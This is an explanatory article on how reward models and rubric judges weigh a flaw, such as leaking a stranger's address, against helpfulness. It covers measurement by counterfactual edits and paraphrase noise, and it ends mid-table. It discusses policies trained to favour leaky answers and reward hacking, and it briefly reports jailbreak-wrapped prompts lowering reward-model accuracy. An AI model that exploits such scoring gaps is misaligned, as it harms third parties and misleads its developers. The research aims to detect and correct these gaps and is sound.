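# How large a reward model's penalty for a flaw is, compared with what it pays for other qualities

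## How one score combines a flaw with other qualities

A reward model, usually a modified language model, reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Developers use that number to pick the best of several answers, or to train another language model to write answers that score higher. An answer can be helpful and fluent but still contain something it shouldn't, and the one number has to reflect both.

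Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that her parcel is marked as delivered but she doesn't have it. One answer explains that the courier left it at the wrong address and that the shop will fetch it. A second answer gives the same explanation and adds the home address of the customer who has the parcel, so that she can collect it herself. The address makes the answer more useful to her, but it leaks another person's private data. If the reward model subtracts 0.5 points for the leak and adds 0.8 for the extra help, the second answer scores 0.3 points higher than the first.

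The reward model did lower the score for the leak. That fall of 0.5, with everything else in the answer held fixed, is the flaw penalty, and the rise of 0.8 is the offsetting gain. Neither amount appears in the output, because a reward model returns only totals. To see them, someone has to score more versions of the answer. If the plain clean answer scores 2.0, and if the two effects simply add up (in a real reward model they may not), the versions compare like this:

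| Version of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean, with the basic explanation | 2.0 |
| Leaks an address that is of no use to her | 1.5 |
| Leaks the address she needs | 2.3 |
| Clean, and just as helpful by some other route | 2.8 |

The clean answer that helps just as much ranks first, 0.5 points above the leaky one. So the leaky answer ranks first only when the candidates include no such clean answer. That may be common, since the leaked fact is often what makes the answer helpful.

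### How a reward model learns from pairs

In the usual recipe, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers then add a small layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Training adjusts both the model and the layer so that chosen answers score above rejected ones.

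The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. In the parcel example, the leaky answer scores 0.3 higher, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, so the formula gives it a 57% chance. Against a clean answer that is equally helpful, the leaky answer scores 0.5 lower and still has a 38% chance. A penalty of 0.5 is therefore quite mild, even when no other quality offsets it. The penalty would have to be about 4.6 points to reduce the flawed answer's chance to 1%.

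For each pair, training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and grows as the chosen answer falls behind. If an annotator picks the clean answer in the parcel pair, the loss is about 0.85, and training raises the clean answer's score and lowers the leaky one's. If the annotator picks the leaky answer, the loss is about 0.55 and the scores move in the opposite directions. In both cases the label applies to the whole answer, without specifying that a leak should lower the score by 0.5 or that the leak decided the choice.

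The percentages are reliable only if the formula's assumptions hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in that number matters, and the pairs are independent, with no effects of individual annotators. It warns that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, some annotators would reject any answer containing a stranger's address, however useful, while others would not mind or would not notice, and no single score difference describes both groups. It is therefore safer to read 57% as the 0.3-point difference expressed in a more familiar unit than as a forecast of a vote.

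### Which scores can be compared

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes that adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither how its answers compare nor which is best, so Bradley-Terry training does not determine that constant. If a leaky answer scores 2.3 under one prompt and a clean answer scores 1.1 under another, those two scores alone cannot be used to estimate how much the leak lowered the score.

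In practice, the general level of scores carries some information about which prompts have good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but when they kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the average helpfulness of the kept answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general level is therefore useful for filtering a dataset, but it does not help to measure the penalty for a flaw. For that, researchers compare two versions of one answer to the same prompt.

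Doubling every score preserves the rankings, as shifting them does, but it also raises the leaky answer's lead to 0.6 and its 57% to 65%. A penalty of 0.5 in one reward model may therefore mean something different in another. The penalty's size relative to a gain in the same model, here 0.5 lost against 0.8 gained, can still be compared across models.

### Judges, rubrics and compensation

Instead of training a separate scorer, developers sometimes prompt a language model to compare or grade answers. This is called an LLM judge. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes these off-the-shelf judges from scalar reward models, which return one score per answer, and from generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a preference. The simplest way to get a reward from a judge, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses as a baseline, is to have it rate an answer from 1 to 10 and rescale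 the rating to a 0–1 range.

A rubric splits the rating into a list of weighted criteria, and the judge checks the answer against each one. Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights. In the standard version, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, the score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that apply, divided by the sum of the positive weights and clipped to between 0 and 1. Lambert reprints a prompt for generating science rubrics in which desirable criteria receive weights from 1 to 5 and pitfalls receive −1 or −2.

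A rubric for the parcel case with weights in that range might give 4 points for explaining what happened, 3 for telling the customer how to get the parcel today, and −2 for revealing another person's data. The clean answer scores 4 out of 7, or 0.57. The leaky answer scores 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 out of 7, or 0.71, so it ranks higher even when the judge catches the leak and applies the penalty.

A scoring rule allows compensation when enough gain on one quality makes up for a failure on another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", so strong performance on extras can offset failure on essentials. Anyone can see this from the weights in a rubric. The weights in a learned reward model are not visible, but the Bradley-Terry setup does not rule out compensation, since the training loss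 depends only on total scores.

It is often desirable for an answer's other qualities to make up for a flaw. A clumsy sentence in an otherwise excellent answer should lower the score only slightly. But a plain sum treats disclosing a stranger's address the same way as a clumsy sentence, except for the size of the penalty.

A system can also combine the two kinds of scorer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep a Bradley-Terry reward model as the main score and use an LLM judge to check each answer for a list of unwanted behaviours. They subtract a fixed 0.5 for every behaviour the judge finds. This number is a penalty weight, which multiplies a detected flaw before the subtraction. The parcel example has the same number, but the two reward models may use different scales.

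### Unnoticed, underweighted or outbid

When a flawed answer ranks first, the cause can be one of three quite different failures, and the ranking alone does not reveal which.

The flaw may go undetected. The leaky answer would then score 2.8 in the table above, with full credit for the help and nothing deducted for the address. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) tested an OpenAI reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, with no unsafe requests in its data. They gave it prompts that called for a refusal, each with four answers: an ideal refusal, two poor ones (judgemental in tone, for instance) and one that contained the disallowed content. The scores showed no separation between the three kinds of answer. A rubric can likewise miss a flaw that its criteria don't cover. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to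 300 clinical cases and recorded how an ordinary summed rubric reward changed. Adding a recommendation for an unwarranted, high-risk test changed the reward by +0.3 points, with no penalty because no criterion forbade it.

The scorer may also notice the flaw but give it too little weight. In the same experiment, deleting the critical recommendation from an answer lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of rewording an answer without changing its meaning, which moved the reward by about one point. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, so an answer that drops the recommendation and names such an item scores well above the original. Giving the criteria equal weights does not guarantee that this won't happen. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that even when a judge correctly tells satisfied criteria from unsatisfied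 ones, the gap between its scores is wider for some criteria than for others, so criteria with the same nominal weight contribute unequal amounts.

The remaining possibility is that the penalty is reasonable on average but outweighed in particular cases. Suppose that, across thousands of support conversations, a leak lowers the score by 0.5 and the leaked detail typically adds 0.2 for helpfulness. The clean answer scores higher in almost all of them, so the average looks fine. But in the parcel case the address adds 0.8, and the leaking answer scores higher. Any method that sets weights by an average can have this problem. Mu and colleagues repaired their reward model by adding weighted rule terms to its score. They wanted better answers to score at least one point above worse ones, and chose the weights to reduce the average shortfall across all pairs. That average can be low even when some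 pairs are in the wrong order, so they also counted how often a non-ideal answer outranked the ideal one, and found that the rule terms greatly reduced that error rate.

These three kinds of failure need different fixes. Raising the penalty weight does nothing for a flaw the model doesn't detect, because there is no detection for the weight to multiply. It is the right fix for a flaw that is detected but underweighted. If other qualities outweigh the penalty only in particular cases, the weight must be high enough for the penalty to exceed the largest gain from those qualities. That gain may be much larger than the typical one, and perhaps nobody had seen it when the weight was set.

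### Two uses of the score

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses the same rubric score for both common purposes, choosing between finished answers and training a model.

Choosing is usually done by best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. By the formula, 57% of annotators would have preferred the leaky answer and 43% the clean one, but if those two are the candidates, the user gets the leaky answer every time because it scores higher.

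Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers, called the policy. The reward model scores the policy's answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the group-based variant that Baldo and colleagues use, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the update depends on how far each answer's score is above or below the group's average. If a group consists of three plain clean answers at 2.0 and the leaky one at 2.3, the average is 2.075. The leaky answer, at +0.225, becomes more likely, and the clean ones, at −0.075 each, become less likely. If the clean and fully helpful answer at 2.8 replaces one of the plain answers, best-of-n would pick it and discard the leaky one. But the group average rises only to 2.275, so under reinforcement learning the leaky answer is still above average and becomes slightly more likely.

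Many implementations, including that of Yu and colleagues, also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the group with one leaky answer and three identical clean ones, this makes the push practically the same whether the leaky answer leads by 0.3 points or 0.03. A penalty that narrows the lead without reversing it therefore has almost no effect in that group.

To stop the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of score, developers often subtract a further term from the reward. The objective becomes

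$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference, usually the policy as it stood before this training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Lambert explains, the term grows large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference considered unlikely. The same construction works with a judge in place of a reward model: *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies it to the single number that an LLM judge gives after reading a whole rubric.

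The KL term does not measure privacy. It discourages leaks to the extent that the starting policy rarely leaked, and it discourages harmless changes of style in the same way. It is also optional. Yu and colleagues train without it, and the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* omit it by default, so keeping a flaw out depends mostly on the reward itself.

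## Measuring the penalty by adding a single flaw

Comparing a reward model's average scores for leaky and clean answers doesn't isolate the penalty for a leak, because leaky answers tend to differ from clean ones in other ways. They may be longer, or come from a weaker language model that also makes spelling mistakes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this comparison the naive method and note that it can show a large effect for a property that doesn't affect the reward model's scores at all.

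It is safer to take one answer and change only whether it has the flaw. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and if they differ in no other way, the difference between their scores is the flaw penalty for that answer. Real pairs do differ in other ways, so most of the work is in keeping those differences small and estimating how much they affect the measured penalty.

### Making the pairs

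The test starts from clean answers and adds the flaw. Reber and colleagues found that the effect of adding a property to answers that lack it can differ substantially from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. With leaks like the one in the parcel case, for example, deleting the leaked fact removes useful information along with the flaw.

A language model then inserts the flaw. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one property of an answer and nothing else. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to list the words in the answer that bear on the chosen property, then rewrite the answer while keeping its edits near those words. When they dropped that last instruction, the edits strayed further from the original. On a dataset of harmful requests, the average distance in meaning between an answer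 and its edited version rose from 0.36 to 0.48, where 0 means identical in meaning.

Next, someone has to check that the flaw is present and that the rest of the answer is unchanged. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two LLM judges graded the edits for a sample of 50 answer pairs on a scale from 1 (a failed or heavily altered rewrite) to 10 (a minimal edit that preserved everything else). One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits, so the check was not fully independent. Reber and colleagues read samples by hand and found GPT-4o answering questions it was supposed to rewrite. When asked to add negative sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it also produced phrases like "annoyingly the same size". Readers can easily see whether the intended change was made, but they may overlook unintended ones, such as a corrected comma or a slightly warmer tone.

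Finally, the reward model scores both versions and the developer subtracts one score from the other. Some studies also score a third answer. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much higher the preferred answer scores than a fixed rejected answer, before and after an edit to surface features such as formatting. The rejected answer's score cancels, so the change in this gap equals the difference between the two versions' scores. *DynaCF* takes the absolute value of the change, which suits a test of stability, but a measure of the penalty must keep the sign because inserting a flaw sometimes raises the score.

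### Four summaries and what they hide

The test yields a list of score drops, one per pair, and there are several ways to condense it. The mean drop is the plainest. Cohen's d divides the mean drop by a standard deviation, which removes the reward model's arbitrary scale. In the paired version the denominator is the standard deviation of the drops themselves:

$$d = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^{\text{clean}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{flawed}})$$

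A third summary is the share of pairs whose ranking flips. This can mean the share in which the flawed version scores below the clean version, or the share in which the flaw lowers an answer's score below that of a different answer it used to outscore. The table applies these summaries to four invented reward models, each tested on 100 pairs.

| Drops in score | Mean drop | Cohen's d | Flawed version scores lower | Falls below a rival that trailed by 0.3 |
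|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.4 in half the pairs, 0.6 in the rest | 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| B: 0.2 in 90 pairs, 3.2 in ten | 0.5 | 0.56 | 100% | 10% |
| C: 1.0 in 80 pairs, a rise of 1.5 in 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| D: 0.009 in half the pairs, 0.011 in the rest | 0.01 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

Models A, B and C have the same mean drop, but B hardly reacts to the flaw in nine out of ten answers, and C scores the flawed version higher in one out of five. Model D has by far the largest Cohen's d, yet its penalty would almost never change a ranking. The paired d divides the mean drop by the spread of the drops, so a tiny drop can produce a large d if it is consistent. Dividing by the spread of scores among ordinary answers instead would show how small D's penalty is. The last column depends as much on the rival as on the flaw. If the rival had trailed by 0.7, model A's figure would have been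 0% instead of 100%.

The fourth summary, a paired significance test, measures how likely chance alone is to produce a mean drop at least this large. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that makes few assumptions about the data. If an edit has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore randomly keeps or flips the sign of each difference, recomputes the test statistic, and repeats this many times. If c of B random rounds give a statistic at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

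All four invented models would pass this test easily, including D. The test statistic equals Cohen's d times the square root of the number of pairs, so with enough pairs any consistent penalty becomes significant, however small. A low p-value is evidence that a penalty exists, but not that it is large enough to matter. Testing many flaws also makes false alarms more likely. Even if no flaw has any effect, twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average. Zang and colleagues therefore use a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

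### What else a rewrite changes

The main source of error is the rewriter. A language model that inserts a leak may also fix the spelling, shorten a sentence or make the tone friendlier, and all of these changes can affect the score. In the parcel example, a useless leak lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.5. If the rewriter also tidies the prose, which raises the score by 0.3, the leaky version scores 1.8 and the penalty appears to be 0.2 rather than 0.5.

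Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. After the language model has added the leak, they would ask it to take the leak out again, then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original answer. In the parcel example, the second rewrite is tidy and has no leak. It scores 2.3 and the first rewrite scores 1.8, so the true penalty is 0.5.

To see why the error cancels, write the score as a sum of two parts:

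$$r = f(W, Z) + g(\xi)$$

Here W is 1 if the flaw is present and 0 if it is absent. Z stands for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ for everything it might disturb, such as spelling or tone. The leaky rewrite scores $f(1,Z) + g(\xi_1)$ and the clean rewrite scores $f(0,Z) + g(\xi_2)$. Both ξ's come from the same rewriter, so $g(\xi_1)$ and $g(\xi_2)$ are equal on average. Subtracting the leaky score from the clean one therefore leaves, on average, the penalty $f(0,Z) - f(1,Z)$.

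This argument assumes that the side effects of a rewrite follow the same distribution in both directions, and that they add to the score without interacting with the flaw. Reber and colleagues prove that if these assumptions hold, the reward is bounded and the answers are a random sample, then the method is unbiased and its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and do not claim that real rewriters meet them.

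The assumptions behind double rewriting probably fail for some flaws. A rewriter trained to be safe might add a warning whenever it adds dangerous advice and remove the warning when it removes the advice. The warning would then count as part of the flaw's effect. Reber and colleagues print a similar example, in which GPT-4o was asked to make an answer more negative. The answer listed what a criminal justice degree enables people to do, and GPT-4o turned it into a list of what the degree is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. With double rewriting, that whole change counts as an effect of sentiment, although the edit also reversed what the answer claimed. The side effects of rewriting also cancel only on average, so the method estimates the mean drop well but is much less reliable for any single pair.

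The double-rewrite estimate does well where the right answer is known. Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect a review's score, so the correct estimate is close to zero. In one of their examples, a review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Judged by this rewrite alone, the initial vowel appears to lower the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel, left the typos fixed and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it.

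Reber and colleagues then applied the naive method and their own to several reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The naive estimates were much larger than their own for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The result for length is the most surprising, because many researchers believe reward models reward long answers too much. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of this apparent bias may come from the evaluation data, where long answers also tend to be better in other ways. One of the models, OffsetBias, was an attempt to remove such biases from an earlier model, and it had improved less on length by the corrected estimate than by the naive one.

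The result for helpfulness matters more for penalties, because helpfulness is usually the gain that offsets them. Measuring the penalty with careful rewrites and the gain by the naive method makes the gain look too large relative to the penalty. The two are comparable only if they come from the same kind of test, whether that is a pair of edits, a regression or a grid that varies both qualities at once.

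*Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, a small study by Marx, measures how sensitive reward models are to different principles, without a correction. Marx had GPT-4o-mini revise each of 200 rejected answers from a dataset about harmful requests to follow a single principle, such as telling the truth. In this one-factor-at-a-time design, the change in score counts as the reward model's sensitivity to that principle. Two small reward models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, mostly gave the revisions higher scores. Marx acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini writes well-formatted text that reward models score highly anyway, and chose rejected answers partly to limit this problem.

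The confound distorts the results more here because Marx rescaled each model's sensitivities to add up to 1. Suppose the true effects of two principles are 0.1 and 0.3, and polish adds 1.0 to both. Their shares become 46% and 54% instead of 25% and 75%. A shared artefact like this makes a reward model look almost equally sensitive to everything, and the rescaling removes the original sizes that would reveal the problem.

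Later work still treats this as an open problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) represents the differences between answers with one coordinate for each of seven named properties, plus another for changes that different kinds of rewrite have in common. This extra coordinate is meant to learn the polish so that it can be set aside, whereas double rewriting subtracts it. The coordinate would also miss a side effect that occurs only when the rewriter inserts one particular flaw, because the other rewrites don't share it.

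### Penalties that leave the ranking unchanged

Jiang and colleagues test whether an edit changes which of two answers to a prompt a reward model scores higher. They have GPT-4o make the higher-scoring answer worse on one property at a time, for 15 properties including correctness, harmlessness, politeness and the handling of private information. They call an edit a counterfactual if the edited answer now scores lower than the other answer, and a semifactual if it still scores higher.

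The opening example is a request for help with a chemistry exam. The better answer advises the student to revise bonding types and practise with a friend, and the worse one vaguely suggests reading a book. Making the better answer vaguer lowers its score, but it still wins. Changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" makes it lose. The reward model penalises both edits, but a test that recorded only which answer won would miss the first penalty.

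The main experiments used three open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion, and 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. For 76% to 83% of the winning answers, depending on the dataset, at least one of the 15 edits flipped the ranking. For 86% to 99%, at least one edit left it unchanged. Penalties too small to change the outcome may therefore be very common, but the second range isn't enough to show this. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the edits that left the ranking unchanged, which they call semifactuals, include some that raised the winner's score. Distinguishing these from small penalties requires looking at the scores as well as the flips.

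In one example about a phone number, the winning answer declines to give out private information, and the losing answer tries to find out details about the number's owner. The two smaller reward models share an architecture but differ in training data, and only the newer one had trained on examples of harmful requests. For the older model, each of the five edits that most lowered the winning answer's score put it below the losing answer, including edits to tone and assertiveness. For the newer model, only two of the top five edits reversed the ranking, the one concerning private information and the one that made the answer less informative. Making the answer more harmful was also among the five, but it didn't lower the score enough to reverse the ranking.

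Whether that penalty is too small in a wider sense depends on the answer it is compared against. An answer made slightly worse should still beat a terrible one, and an answer that started with a large lead can stay ahead even after a large penalty. The flip rate depends on both the penalty and the lead, so it can't measure the penalty on its own.

A simpler test in the same paper does without the rival. Jiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often made polite deflections rude by inserting two words, so that "What do you mean?" became "What the hell do you mean?". They collected 110 such pairs and counted how often the rude version outscored the polite one. The rude version scored higher in 75%, 51% and 56% of pairs for the three OpenAssistant models, so none of them reliably penalised the insult. The figures were 30% and 15% for two stronger models with 8 billion parameters, OffsetBias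 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. All of these reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages mainly describe that generation. The same test can be used on any reward model, and a two-word edit leaves little room for differences in polish to affect the scores.

### How far a harmless rewording moves the score

Most flaws take more than two words to insert, and scores move when the wording changes even if the meaning doesn't. A penalty must be larger than these shifts to have a consistent effect. If a harmless paraphrase typically shifts the score by 0.6 points, it will often offset a penalty of 0.5.

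Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. They applied 28 transformations that shouldn't change which answer is better, from adding quotation marks to paraphrasing with another language model, and counted how often the reward models still scored the better answer higher. Paraphrasing the prompt and both answers lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points for at least seven of the ten models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the best of the five in the rudeness test, fell from 91% to 75%. Wu and colleagues can't guarantee that every paraphrase kept the meaning, so part of the drop may be legitimate. Some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the raw scores a lot, so accuracy understates the noise.

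The prompt can matter even more than the wording of the answer. One item in the safety set asks for the passport number of the user's roofer, and the reward model is correct when it scores a refusal above an answer that supplies a number. Wu and colleagues wrapped such requests in jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a language model break its safety rules, and left the answers unchanged. With one of these wrappers, the accuracy of InternLM2-20B-Reward dropped from 87% to 32%, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 stayed at about 90%. A refusal and a leak differ in more than one property, so this test doesn't isolate the penalty for a single flaw. The drop is still a good reason to test a flaw under several kinds of prompt before trusting a single average.

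Zang and colleagues ran a larger and more recent version of the same kind of test, on 26 reward models. They convert each score difference into a confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins. They then compute Cohen's d and the permutation test for the loss of confidence after each of ten changes. Five of the changes add noise to the prompt, such as typos or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the style of the answers. On ordinary chat prompts, replacing words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, and translating the answers into another language did so for 22. The largest effect sizes in those two tests were 0.45 and 0.74, and noise in the prompt reduced confidence less.

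Newer training doesn't seem to have removed the problem. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a successor to the Skywork model above, had effect sizes of 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation, compared with 0.44 for both in its predecessor. A good result on one kind of rewording also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 showed no significant loss under synonyms or translation in this test, but paraphrasing reduced its accuracy from 83% to 68% in the test by Wu and colleagues.

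These effect sizes measure noise. The same procedure would measure the penalty for a flaw if the edit added one, but raw scores would then be better than confidence. Confidence follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the top, so a one-point penalty lowers it by only 0.4 percentage points when an answer's lead shrinks from 6 points to 5, but by 24 percentage points when the lead goes from +0.5 to −0.5.

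Zang and colleagues also tested whether the noise affects training. They took five reward models with small confidence losses and five with large ones, and used each to train two copies of the same language model, one on clean data and one on data with the ten kinds of change mixed in. The larger the reward model's confidence loss, the more often the copy trained on altered data lost to the clean-data copy when GPT-5 judged them, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The relationship is probably weaker across all 26 reward models, since these ten came from the two ends of the range.

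A test of a flaw penalty therefore needs a control. Alongside the flawed versions, a developer should score harmless paraphrases of the same clean answers, written by the same language model, and compare the two sets of score changes. Averaging reduces the effect of wording on the estimated penalty, but not on individual comparisons. Suppose paraphrasing scatters scores with a standard deviation of 0.6 and the penalty is 0.5. A hundred pairs are enough to estimate the mean drop quite precisely. But when a clean answer and a flawed one are worded independently, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the scatter is roughly normal, the flawed answer still scores higher 28% of the time, even when it is no better in any other way.

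Training can reduce the noise. Wu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that punishes a reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here s is the human rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, and α, which they set to 10, controls how much weight consistency gets. On the safety questions, the accuracy lost to paraphrasing shrank from 11.8 to 3.9 percentage points, but accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 84.6% to 78.9%. Wu and colleagues note that the training data contained no explicit safety examples. Another possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that training a reward model to give similar texts similar scores may also make it less responsive to small edits that change the meaning. An answer with one added address looks a lot like a paraphrase of the same answer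 without it, so it's worth measuring the flaw penalty again after training for consistency.

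## Comparing the penalty with the gains that offset it

Whether a reward model's penalty for a flaw is large depends on how much other qualities raise the score. Suppose a leak lowers the score by 0.5 points. Leaky answers will rarely win because of a fuller explanation that adds 0.1 points, but they will often win because of a warmer tone that adds 2 points.

The exchange rate between two qualities is the ratio of their effects on the score. In the parcel example, the leak lowers the score by 0.5 points and the extra help raises it by 0.8, so the penalty for the leak is 0.625 times the gain from the extra help. This ratio can be compared across reward models, unlike the point values.

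### Where the idea comes from

Economists use a similar quantity, the marginal rate of substitution, for people choosing between goods. An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally satisfying, such as many apples with few pears or few apples with many pears. The steepness of the curve at a given point is the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good the person would give up there for a little more of the other. For a reward model, an indifference curve joins possible answers to one prompt that get the same score.

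*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applies this to the ranking of whole language models. The platform measures each model's accuracy on a task, along with its speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combines these into one score. To convert memory into accuracy, it sorts the models by accuracy and, for each pair of neighbours, divides the difference in memory saved by the difference in accuracy. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate. If one more point of accuracy takes an extra 0.5 gigabytes of memory on average, each gigabyte saved counts as two points of accuracy.

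Ma and colleagues assume that neighbouring models are equally useful overall, so a model that is more accurate than its neighbour must be worse in some other way. When one model beats its neighbour on both accuracy and memory, there is no trade-off, but they ignore the sign of the difference and treat it as one. They need such assumptions because they cannot observe anyone's preferences directly, and they present the result as a default that users can change.

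A reward model's trade-offs between qualities are easier to measure because anyone who can run the model can score any pair of answers, rather than having to infer the trade-offs from existing answers.

### The break-even gain

In the simplest case the score is linear. Let h be the helpfulness of an answer on some scale, and let f be 1 if the answer has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r = a + b\,h - p\,f$$

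Here p is the flaw penalty and b is the number of points that one level of help adds. A clean answer with help h scores $a + bh$. A flawed answer with g more levels of help scores $a + b(h+g) - p$. The two are equal when

$$g^* = \frac{p}{b}$$

The break-even gain is the increase in helpfulness that offsets the penalty. If the penalty is 0.5 points and each level of helpfulness adds 0.4 points, the break-even gain is 1.25 levels, whether the answer without the flaw was poor or excellent.

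Suppose help is scored from 0 to 4. Raising the penalty to 1.7 points would push the break-even gain to 4.25 levels, more than the scale contains, so help alone could never offset the flaw. A linear score can therefore rule out compensation in practice if the penalty exceeds the most the other quality can add. But an answer can improve in several ways at once, and the flawed answer scores higher whenever its combined gains exceed the penalty. Help, tone and formatting together may therefore offset a penalty that is too large for help alone.

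The linear formula fails if the two effects interact, for instance if a reward model gives less credit for help when the answer leaks. One more term covers the simplest version of this:

$$r = a + b\,h - p\,f + c\,f h, \qquad g^* = \frac{p - c\,h}{b + c}$$

The formula for $g^*$ holds while $b + c$ is positive. The penalty at help level h is now $p - ch$, and each level of help adds $b + c$ points to a flawed answer instead of b. With p = 0.5 and b = 0.4 as before, and a clean answer at level 1, the break-even gain varies a lot with c:

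| c | Penalty at level 1 | Points per level of help in a flawed answer | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 levels |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 levels |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 levels |
| −0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | none |

At c = −0.2, the flawed answer would need help at level 4.5 to offset the penalty, and the scale doesn't go that high. At c = −0.4, extra help raises the score only when the answer doesn't have the flaw.

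Measuring the two effects separately misses the interaction. In the row with c = −0.2, a developer who adds the leak to answers at level 1 finds a penalty of 0.7. Dividing that by the value of help in clean answers, 0.4 points per level, gives an estimated break-even gain of 1.75 levels, half the true one. At c = +0.2, the same procedure gives 0.75 levels instead of 0.5, so the penalty looks harder to offset than it is.

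### Exchange rates in a real reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of many qualities, including privacy breaches, on a reward model's score at once. It used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which contains 160,800 pairs of answers and records which answer a human chose in each pair. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features, nearly all of them as present or absent. An answer counts as a privacy breach if it might infringe on someone's privacy, for example by publishing their personal details.

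They then regressed the reward model's scores on the labels:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text t has feature τ, and $\beta_\tau$ is the number of points that go with the feature when the other labels stay the same. The constant $\alpha_i$ is a fixed effect, one for each pair. It absorbs whatever the two answers share, above all the prompt, so only differences within pairs affect the coefficients.

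Revel and colleagues ran the regression on two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The earlier model had learned from web search answers, summaries and synthetic instructions. The later one had also trained on the helpful-harmless data. Their scores span similar ranges, about 14 to 15 points from lowest to highest. These are some of the coefficients:

| Feature of the answer | Before training on the data | After |
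|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
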